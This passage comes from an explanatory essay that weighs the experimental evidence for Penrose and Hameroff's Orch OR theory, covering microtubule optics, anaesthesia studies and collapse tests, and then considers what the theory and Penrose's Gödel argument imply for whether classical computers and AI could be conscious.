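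Some writers treat the gap between 2.3 and 6.6 nanometres as a sign of quantum coherence. Ma and Wang call coherent migration the more natural reading, and *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* cites the experiment as support for "quantum coherent energy transfer". Kalra and colleagues themselves describe the energy as hopping and diffusing. They suggest that the gap arises because some of the amino acids sit too close together for the simulation's approximations to hold.

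How long the energy survives also doesn't show how long coherence lasts. By the team's figures, the energy moves around for about 3.5 nanoseconds, but it could be hopping at random, without coherence, the whole time. The 6.6 nanometres it travels is less than the length of one tubulin, while Orch OR needs coherence across thousands of neurons.

The anaesthetics' effect is interesting but small, and it may not be specific to them. The distance was also shorter, at 4.6 nanometres, with vinblastine, a cancer drug that binds tubulin, although vinblastine also changes how the tubulins assemble. Kalra and colleagues think the anaesthetics bind weakly at many sites and alter the electrical screening between amino acids. They also doubt that living things use this property of tubulin.

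*Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues, 2024) makes a better case for a collective quantum effect. In superradiance, many molecules share one excitation and emit light together, much faster than any of them would alone. The team simulated structures with more than 100,000 tryptophans and found states that should emit thousands of times faster than a single tryptophan. Disorder severely weakens the effect. In a centriole, a barrel-shaped structure built from microtubules, variation in the tryptophans' energies comparable to the thermal energy at room temperature cut the enhancement from about 3,600 times to about 20.

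Babcock and colleagues measured the fraction of absorbed light that tryptophan re-emitted. It was 10.6 percent in separate tubulins and 17.6 percent in microtubules, though the second figure is the midpoint of a range, because microtubules scatter light and the team could not tell exactly how much. Superradiance would produce an increase like this, because faster emission leaves less time to lose energy in other ways. But the fraction would also rise if microtubules lost less energy in those other ways. Babcock and colleagues think this unlikely, because the fraction was lower in tubulin than in free tryptophan, but they did not measure how quickly the light is emitted, which they would need to do to rule it out.

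The conditions also differed greatly from those in a neuron. Babcock and colleagues used freeze-dried microtubules from pig brain, stabilised them with the drug taxol, and lit them with an ultraviolet lamp. Cells do emit extremely faint light as a by-product of metabolism, but the team says any connection with tryptophan networks is far from clear.

If the superradiance is real, a quantum effect involving many tubulins can survive at room temperature, so "too warm and wet" is not enough to rule out all such effects. But in this effect tryptophans share an electronic excitation, and the brightest states last only hundreds of femtoseconds. Orch OR instead needs superpositions in which atomic nuclei are displaced, because without displaced mass there is almost no gravitational energy to cause a collapse.

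Other experiments come closer to a living brain. Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group has reported that microtubules resonate at frequencies from kilohertz to terahertz, and that driving these resonances in cultured neurons changes how the neurons fire. Ma and Wang think this supports a functional role for the resonances, but they want independent confirmation that the effect occurs in an intact brain and meets Orch OR's quantum conditions. Resonance alone is not evidence of superposition, because classical objects such as bells also resonate.

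Christian Kerskens and colleagues reported a brain-scan signal that followed the heartbeat in awake people, and interpreted it as a sign of entanglement. A critic replied that blood flow and the pulsing of the brain could produce a similar signal, and Ma and Wang found no independent replication. Even if Kerskens is right about entanglement, the signal comes from protons in the brain and is not evidence that microtubules are involved.

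### Do anaesthetics work through microtubules?

Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this in Wiest's laboratory. They exposed eight male rats to 4 percent isoflurane in a chamber and timed how long each took to lose the ability to turn over when placed on its back, the usual sign that a rodent is unconscious. After three to six sessions, they injected the rats with epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules and readily enters the brain, and kept testing for up to 22 days.

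After receiving the drug, seven of the eight rats took longer to lose consciousness, and the average increase across all eight was 69 seconds. The effect size was d = 1.9, meaning the averages before and after differed by almost two standard deviations. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

The main weakness is that the tests with epothilone always came after the tests without it. Rats can build up a tolerance to isoflurane, so they might have taken longer to pass out in the later tests anyway. Khan and colleagues checked this in four rats without epothilone, and over about 70 days their time to pass out also rose by 69 seconds. The match with the main experiment is partly a coincidence, because this series ran much longer. For the main experiment, the team's most cautious estimate is that tolerance added 40 seconds, and some of their data suggest it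 added nothing.

Forty seconds is too short to explain an average delay of 69 seconds. But the drug sessions included eight outliers, and when Khan and colleagues exclude them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the delay is 13 to 43 seconds, which tolerance could explain. A second group of rats given only dummy injections on the same timetable would have made the result much more convincing.

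One mouse study did use separate control groups. Li, You, Martyn and their colleagues (2025) gave mice one of several drugs for two to five weeks, with 11 or 12 mice in each group, and then raised the isoflurane in steps to find the concentration at which half of them could no longer right themselves.

| Drug | Main effect on microtubules | Isoflurane needed | With saline instead |
|---|---|---|---|
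| Epothilone D | stabilises | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | stabilises | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | destabilises | 0.74% | 0.98% |

Epothilone D, a close relative of the drug in the rat study, made the mice easier to anaesthetise. Vinblastine did the same, although it has the opposite effect on microtubules. Paclitaxel made the mice slightly more resistant. The team also tested morphine, which can alter microtubule proteins, and those mice needed clearly more isoflurane (1.16 percent, against 0.97 percent with saline). But morphine also acts on opioid receptors, so its effect may have other causes.

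Wiest writes in *Conscious active inference II* that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that microtubule drugs interact with isoflurane, and Ma and Wang say that it broadly replicated the rat result. The mouse study does confirm some interaction. But Ma and Wang also say Orch OR predicts that microtubule-stabilising drugs should delay or weaken anaesthesia, and epothilone D did the opposite in the mice. The two studies used different species, drugs and doses, so the mouse result doesn't refute the rat result. Li and colleagues also admit that plain saline was an imperfect control, because it lacked the solvents in some of the drugs.

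Even a clean result would have a classical explanation. Like colchicine, a drug that alters microtubules may disrupt the delivery of supplies to synapses. Khan and colleagues accept that their results may fit classical theories. *In vivo changes in zebrafish anesthetic sensitivity* (Dubey, Datta and colleagues, 2026) examines a motor protein that carries mitochondria, the cell's power supplies, along microtubules. Zebrafish larvae that lacked this protein were more sensitive to the anaesthetics propofol and etomidate. In neurons from normal fish, both drugs slowed the movement of mitochondria. An anaesthetic can therefore interfere with transport on microtubules without any quantum computation inside them.

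Isoflurane also has well-studied targets other than microtubules. It strengthens the response of GABA-A receptors, which quieten neurons, and *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* treats this as its main action. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* identifies a calcium channel as another target, and *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes how isoflurane can deprive synapses of energy by inhibiting mitochondria. Khan and colleagues argue that since other proteins may fully explain isoflurane's effect on synapses, its effect on microtubules may act on consciousness directly. That is possible, but the argument relies on nobody having yet found an indirect route from microtubules to consciousness.

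A more demanding test of Orch OR would compare anaesthetics of different potency. Potency closely follows how well an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, a pattern known as the Meyer–Overton correlation. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* links this pattern to oily pockets in tubulin where anaesthetics could bind. If Orch OR is right, stronger anaesthetics should disturb quantum effects in microtubules more. Ma and Wang report that so far only computer models have shown this. Kalra and colleagues tested two anaesthetics, too few to establish a correlation.

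One result does suggest that quantum physics plays some part in anaesthesia. In mice, xenon isotopes with nuclear spin are weaker anaesthetics than isotopes without it, although they are almost identical chemically. Ma and Wang point out that a known kind of spin-dependent chemical reaction might explain the difference, and this explanation doesn't require microtubules.

### Looking for collapse under a mountain

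Penrose's claim about gravity could be false regardless of what happens in brains, and physicists have tested a closely related claim. Lajos Diósi had arrived at nearly the same collapse time as Penrose, but he also specified a mechanism. In his model, collapse constantly jostles particles at random, which makes charged particles give off faint radiation. Physicists looked for this radiation with a germanium detector in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, deep under a mountain that blocks most cosmic rays.

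The experimenters found too little radiation for the simplest form of Diósi's model. The model fits this result only if it spreads the mass of each nucleus over a radius of at least about half an ångström (5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres), some twenty thousand times the real radius of a carbon nucleus. In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi and colleagues applied this limit to Orch OR and concluded that the theory is very implausible if collapse works as this model describes.

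A rough calculation shows why. When a sphere of mass m and radius r is in two places a small distance s apart, its gravitational self-energy is about

E ≈ Gm²s²/2r³

If r is half an ångström and the separation s is the width of a carbon nucleus, each nucleus contributes about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ joules. Collapse after half a second would then require around 10²² tubulins, which is about a thousand times more than the 10¹⁹ or so in a whole brain by Ma and Wang's figure. A larger separation would raise the energy, but Hagan and colleagues needed a tiny separation to answer Tegmark's objection.

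The experiment does not rule out Penrose's own version, because he gives a formula for how long a superposition lasts but no mechanism of random jostling. Without the jostling, there is no radiation to detect. This is a legitimate defense, since he did not leave out the jostling in response to the experiment's result. But the experiment does not support his version, and the direct test would still be the crystal-cube experiment that Hameroff and Penrose describe.

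### What would help with the explanatory objection?

None of these experiments examined what an experience is like. The rat and mouse studies recorded whether an animal could turn over, and the optical studies used protein in solution. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) still finds a "significant conceptual gap" between events in microtubules and things like perception and self-awareness. Ma and Wang likewise find that the theory has no rule for which collapses correspond to the redness of red. They do credit Wiest with progress on the unity of experience, but say it requires large metaphysical assumptions.

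Khan and colleagues suggest looking in the brains of living animals for a microtubule signal that weakens or shifts under anaesthesia. Finding one would be good evidence that microtubules are involved in consciousness, but it would not explain why a conscious animal smells cinnamon rather than coffee.

A more useful experiment would compare two moments when a person's neurons fire in the same way but their experience differs. If the state of the microtubules also differed, and in a way Orch OR had predicted, the theory would explain something about experience that neural firing could not. Nobody has reported such a result, and Orch OR does not yet predict what the difference should be.

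## If Orch OR were true, could a classical computer be conscious?

Hameroff and Penrose think a classical computer could not be conscious, for two reasons. In their theory, a conscious moment is an orchestrated collapse, and a classical computer does not compute by means of collapses. Penrose also argues, on logical grounds, that no algorithm can do everything a mathematician's understanding can do. If this logical argument failed, the physical one would still rule out a conscious laptop. The logical argument also doesn't depend on microtubules having anything to do with consciousness.

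### Simulating a collapse

According to Orch OR, collapses happen constantly in a processor, as in all matter. But the processor's random surroundings trigger these collapses, which play no part in its computation. Its bits stay definite, so they never form the organised, isolated superposition that Hameroff and Penrose require.

Suppose a programmer simulated a whole brain, including every tubulin. The program would calculate when each superposition should collapse and which pattern it should leave behind. But the computer would do this by switching ordinary transistors. It would store numbers describing a huge superposition without physically producing one, so under Orch OR even an exact simulation would not be conscious.

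The theory therefore has an answer to a well-known thought experiment. In *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 talk replying to Penrose, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says many of his colleagues would ask at what moment your consciousness would disappear if someone replaced your neurons one by one with silicon chips that did the same job.

Orch OR implies that your consciousness would fade as chips replaced your neurons. Suppose twenty billion tubulins collapse every 25 milliseconds. Once chips have replaced half of the neurons involved, ten billion tubulins are left and a collapse takes 50 milliseconds. With 99 percent replaced, it takes two and a half seconds, and Hameroff and Penrose suspect that such slow moments would be rather dull. Eventually the surroundings would break up the superposition before it reached the threshold for collapse, and the conscious moments would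 stop. Yet if the chips did the same job as the neurons, you would go on saying that you felt fine. Penrose can avoid this result by denying that chips could do the same job, but he needs the logical argument to support that denial.

### Rocks, carrots and quantum computers

Even if collapse happens in all matter, Hameroff and Penrose attribute only flickers of proto-consciousness to a rock. Hameroff (2022), in *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton*, compares these flickers to the random notes of an orchestra tuning up. The flickers in a processor would be of the same kind and would have nothing to do with its program, so there would be no more reason to call a chip conscious when it runs a chatbot than when it runs a payroll.

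Plants are a harder case because they have microtubules. When Litt and colleagues asked whether carrots were conscious, Hameroff replied in 2007 that a carrot might have perhaps one faint conscious moment a month. By the collapse formula, if a billion tubulins take half a second to collapse, about 200 would take a month. That is only some fifteen rings of a single microtubule. A carrot has plenty of those, but they would have to stay isolated for the month. The longest coherence time that Hagan and colleagues calculated was a tenth of a second, and a month is 26 million times longer. Small superpositions are easier to isolate, but it is hard to believe they are that much easier.

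Elsewhere Penrose and Hameroff are more cautious about simple organisms. In their 2013 review, they suggest that microtubules throughout biology do useful quantum computing without consciousness. They speculate that consciousness began with animals like small worms, whose roughly 300 neurons might just reach the threshold in under a minute. Penrose (1996), replying to critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, says he is not claiming any significant consciousness for single cells. He also rules out consciousness in the liver, because its microtubules radiate from a central point and keep growing and shrinking, unlike most microtubules in neurons.

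A quantum computer computes with superpositions, so it comes closer than a laptop to meeting the theory's requirements for consciousness. But in the standard design the computation ends when someone measures the result, and the measurement brings in randomness from outside. Hameroff and Penrose require the superposition to collapse on its own. The superposition must also displace enough mass, and a machine that moved only electrons would need a great many of them.

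Orch OR rules out consciousness in classical computers but not in machines generally. The theory does not require biological material. Hameroff and Penrose discuss creatures living on neutron stars, from Robert Forward's science fiction, and think that such beings might have very intense experiences. A machine that kept a large, organised superposition isolated until it collapsed by itself would seem to meet their conditions.

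Hameroff has recently given what sounds like a different reason for doubting that AI is conscious. According to the OMCAN abstract of his talk, mainstream theories reduce neurons to their membranes, and AI emulates these simplified "zombie neurons", which may be suitable only for non-conscious functions.

Artificial neurons are very simple. A typical one adds up its weighted inputs and applies a basic function to the total, which is far less than even the standard membrane model of a neuron does. But if Orch OR is true, this simplicity isn't why AI lacks consciousness. Even a program that simulated every tubulin in every neuron would lack it, because the program would still run on definite bits.

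### Penrose's four positions

*Shadows of the Mind* distinguishes four views about computers and awareness, which Chalmers quotes in his review.

| Position | Can a computer simulate what a conscious brain does? | Would the simulation be aware? |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no |
| C | no | a full simulation is impossible |
| D | leaves this open | leaves this open |

Position D is only the claim that no scientific account can explain awareness, so someone can combine it with one of the others. Chalmers, for example, holds both A and D. The philosopher John Searle's view is close to B, and Penrose holds C.

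The physical reason alone would support only B. Suppose the brain does work by orchestrated collapse, but the outcome of each collapse is random. A classical computer with a source of random numbers could then imitate a brain's behaviour without being conscious.

Penrose is uncomfortable with B. He writes that a scientist would normally concentrate on what can be observed from outside, and would suspect that a system simulating all the outward effects of consciousness was conscious too. If a classical computer did behave exactly like a conscious person, this standard would favour calling it conscious, while his physical theory would imply that it wasn't. He avoids this conflict only if no computer can ever behave that way, so his position depends heavily on his argument from Gödel.

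### The argument from Gödel

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine could follow. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. Penrose uses a closely related result about computer programs, which *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) traces to Alan Turing.

It concerns claims that some computation will never stop. For example, anyone can see that a search for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run forever. Suppose a procedure A captures all the ways mathematicians have of establishing such claims. Given the number of a program and an input, A stops only if it has established that the program would run forever on that input. Assume also that A is sound, meaning that it never gets this wrong.

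1. List all the programs that take one number as input, and write C_q(n) for program q running on input n.
2. Give A the same number twice, so that it has to consider whether program n runs forever on its own number. This use of A needs only one input, so it is itself a program on the list. Call it program k.
3. Now run program k on the number k. By the way we chose k, C_k(k) is the same computation as A working on the question of whether C_k(k) runs forever.
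4. If A stopped, it would have established that C_k(k) runs forever. But C_k(k) would have stopped too, because it is the same computation, and A would be wrong.
5. A is sound, so A never stops on this question. C_k(k) therefore runs forever, and we have just worked out something that A cannot establish.

If an algorithm A captured all the methods mathematicians use to discover truths, and they knew that A was sound, they would know something A could not prove, so A would not capture all their methods. Penrose concludes that human mathematicians do not discover truths using any algorithm they could know to be sound.

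Chalmers accepts this conclusion and sees no threat to AI in it. He suggests that our reasoning may follow a sound algorithm, but one so complicated, like the brain itself, that nobody could tell it was sound by inspecting it. Gödel was similarly careful in a 1951 lecture that Feferman quotes. He concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Feferman thinks a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, yet he says that Penrose's argument does nothing to support his own view.

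One of Penrose's two replies to the suggestion of an unknowable algorithm is that evolution could not have produced it. The algorithm would have to settle questions beyond the usual axioms of set theory, and answering those was no use to our remote ancestors. Penrose therefore thinks natural selection must have favoured a general capacity to understand. That seems plausible, but someone who believes in AI can agree and add that this capacity is computational.

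His other reply is that although a mathematical robot's finished program might be unimaginably complicated, the procedures that produced it, such as training a neural network, would be known. Modern AI fits this description, since developers know the training procedure much better than they understand the result. Penrose argues that from these procedures one could construct the formal system that captures the robot's mathematics. But one can know how a system came about without knowing that everything it asserts is true. Penrose thinks one could weed out the robot's errors, and he devotes several intricate sections of *Shadows* to arguing that the possibility of errors doesn't defeat his argument.

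### Can we know that our own reasoning is sound?

*Shadows* also contains a second argument, which Chalmers thinks is better and which most reviewers missed. Suppose that some formal system F captures all the methods of proof available to humans, abbreviated as "I am F". I trust my methods, so F must be sound. Adding the true statement "I am F" gives a larger system, F′, which must also be sound. The Gödel sentence of F′, a statement that F′ cannot prove if it is consistent, must then be true. But I reached this conclusion using only F and the assumption that I am F, which are the resources of F′. F′ could therefore prove its own Gödel sentence, which is impossible if F′ is sound, so I am not F.

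Chalmers, drawing on discussions with Daryl McCullough, replies that the problem comes from the assumption "I trust my methods". Suppose a sentence G amounts to "I do not believe G". If I believed G, I would notice that I believed it and so contradict myself. So if I am consistent, I don't believe G. If I am also certain that I am consistent, I can conclude that I don't believe G. But that conclusion is equivalent to G, so I now believe G and have contradicted myself. The contradiction follows whether or not I am a computer. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty.

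Penrose answers that certainty about oneself is safe if one limits what it covers. He imagines a reasoner that makes pronouncements only on whether particular computations run forever, and is always right. It can privately believe in its own soundness without contradiction, because the troublesome sentence G is not about whether a computation runs forever and the reasoner never has to pronounce on it. (If the reasoner were a computer, G would be such a sentence, which is why Penrose still blames the assumption that we are computers.)

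He is right that one can believe in one's own soundness without contradiction. But his reasoner is always right by definition, whereas mathematicians have to justify their confidence. F also has to include every method that humans could ever come to accept, not just those now in the textbooks, and nobody has surveyed them all. Gottlob Frege's formal theory of sets turned out to be inconsistent. Penrose mentions this case and rightly calls such errors correctable, but it shows that a great logician can trust axioms that contradict one another.

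Aaronson would bet his left leg that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and those of set theory seem consistent to him too. About set theory with one especially strong extra axiom, he says "Beats me". He is guessing from experience, and Gödel's theorem doesn't stop a computer from guessing in the same way. I find this the most convincing objection to Penrose because it explains how we can be confident in our mathematics without the certainty that Penrose's argument depends on.

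If the Gödel argument works, it also requires more than just non-computable physics. A machine with an "oracle", a device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program will stop, could do things that no computer can. But a version of the argument applies to that machine as well, and to machines with stronger oracles. Penrose accepts that the physics of understanding must therefore go beyond all of these. Orch OR doesn't yet contain any rule for how a collapse selects its pattern, let alone one this powerful. Penrose calls his reasons for expecting non-computability from quantum gravity "admittedly far from conclusive".

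Even an oracle in the brain would leave consciousness as puzzling as before. Aaronson finds an oracle just as "robotic" as a computer and asks whether giving the brain a big hardware upgrade makes consciousness less mysterious. This is Churchland's explanatory objection applied to non-computability instead of quantum coherence.

### What AI mathematics changes

*Shadows* includes a dialogue with a fictional robot whose mathematical understanding is slightly ahead of humanity's. Penrose wrote in 1996 that he certainly did not believe a computer-controlled robot could hold such a fluent, intelligent-sounding conversation. He expected that sensitive questioning would usually expose a computer's lack of genuine understanding. When asked what humans could do better than robots, he answered anything in which understanding mattered, such as some chess problems that were easy for people and hard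 for machines.

AI systems now converse easily, and in 2026 they solved major open problems in mathematics. Penrose had argued that a computer giving stored answers would only borrow the understanding of whoever wrote them. This can't fully explain the new results, because no one had found the solutions before. Unless these systems are conscious, very high-level research mathematics does not require conscious understanding.

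The results don't refute Penrose's claim that no single algorithm covers everything human understanding could ever establish about which computations run forever. By listing every possible proof, a computer could eventually find one for any theorem that follows from a fixed set of axioms, so even Penrose would agree that a machine could in principle prove such a theorem. However many theorems AI proves, it might be unable to prove the next one.

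Still, this defence is weaker than it looks. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a person produces only a finite amount of output in a lifetime. Some program could always reproduce that output, so no behaviour could show that a person was non-computable. Penrose replied that by this reasoning no observation could ever support any physical theory, since astronomers also have only finitely many measurements of the planets. That is a good reply, but if finite evidence can bear on whether understanding is non-computable, it can also be evidence that it isn't. Every hard problem that a classical computer solves makes it less likely that solving such problems takes new physics.

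None of this affects the physical reason for denying consciousness to computers. Hameroff grants that artificial neural networks can compute and could in principle account for some of what brains do, so he can say that they prove theorems without being conscious. But Hameroff and Penrose suggest that evolution favoured large, non-computable collapses in the human brain because genuine understanding needs them. If unconscious machines can do the mathematics, it is less clear what advantage those collapses gave our ancestors.

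### If Churchland is right

Orch OR could be true even if Churchland's explanatory objection succeeds. Experience might belong to orchestrated collapses as a basic fact, and classical computers would then lack it. But the objection removes a reason to believe this. If quantum collapses don't help explain experience, and there is no good evidence that the required collapses occur in brains, then a computer's lack of them is not a good reason to deny that it is conscious.

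Orch OR has clear implications for whether machines could be conscious, but this doesn't count in its favour, because a theory that consciousness requires pixie dust would have equally clear ones. Aaronson lists some cases that should trouble anyone who thinks the right computation is enough for consciousness. Each person on Earth could simulate one of your neurons by passing slips of paper around, or a gigantic table could list your responses to every possible five-minute conversation. If Orch OR is true, neither would be conscious, because neither involves an orchestrated collapse. The pixie dust theory would also rule out both, since neither contains pixie dust.

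The same cases show why rejecting Orch OR gives us no reason to think that computers *are* conscious. Anyone who believes that they are, or could be, still has to say which computations are enough for consciousness and why. Churchland's objection doesn't answer that, and she could fairly ask what computation explains about the smell of cinnamon.

There are also reasons to doubt machine consciousness that don't depend on Orch OR. Aaronson rejects Penrose's views on Gödel and sees no need for new physics, yet he takes seriously the idea that a conscious being might have to be impossible to copy. Anyone can copy a program, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state exactly. If who you are depends on such states in your brain, you differ from any program that now exists, whether or not quantum states collapse in your microtubules.
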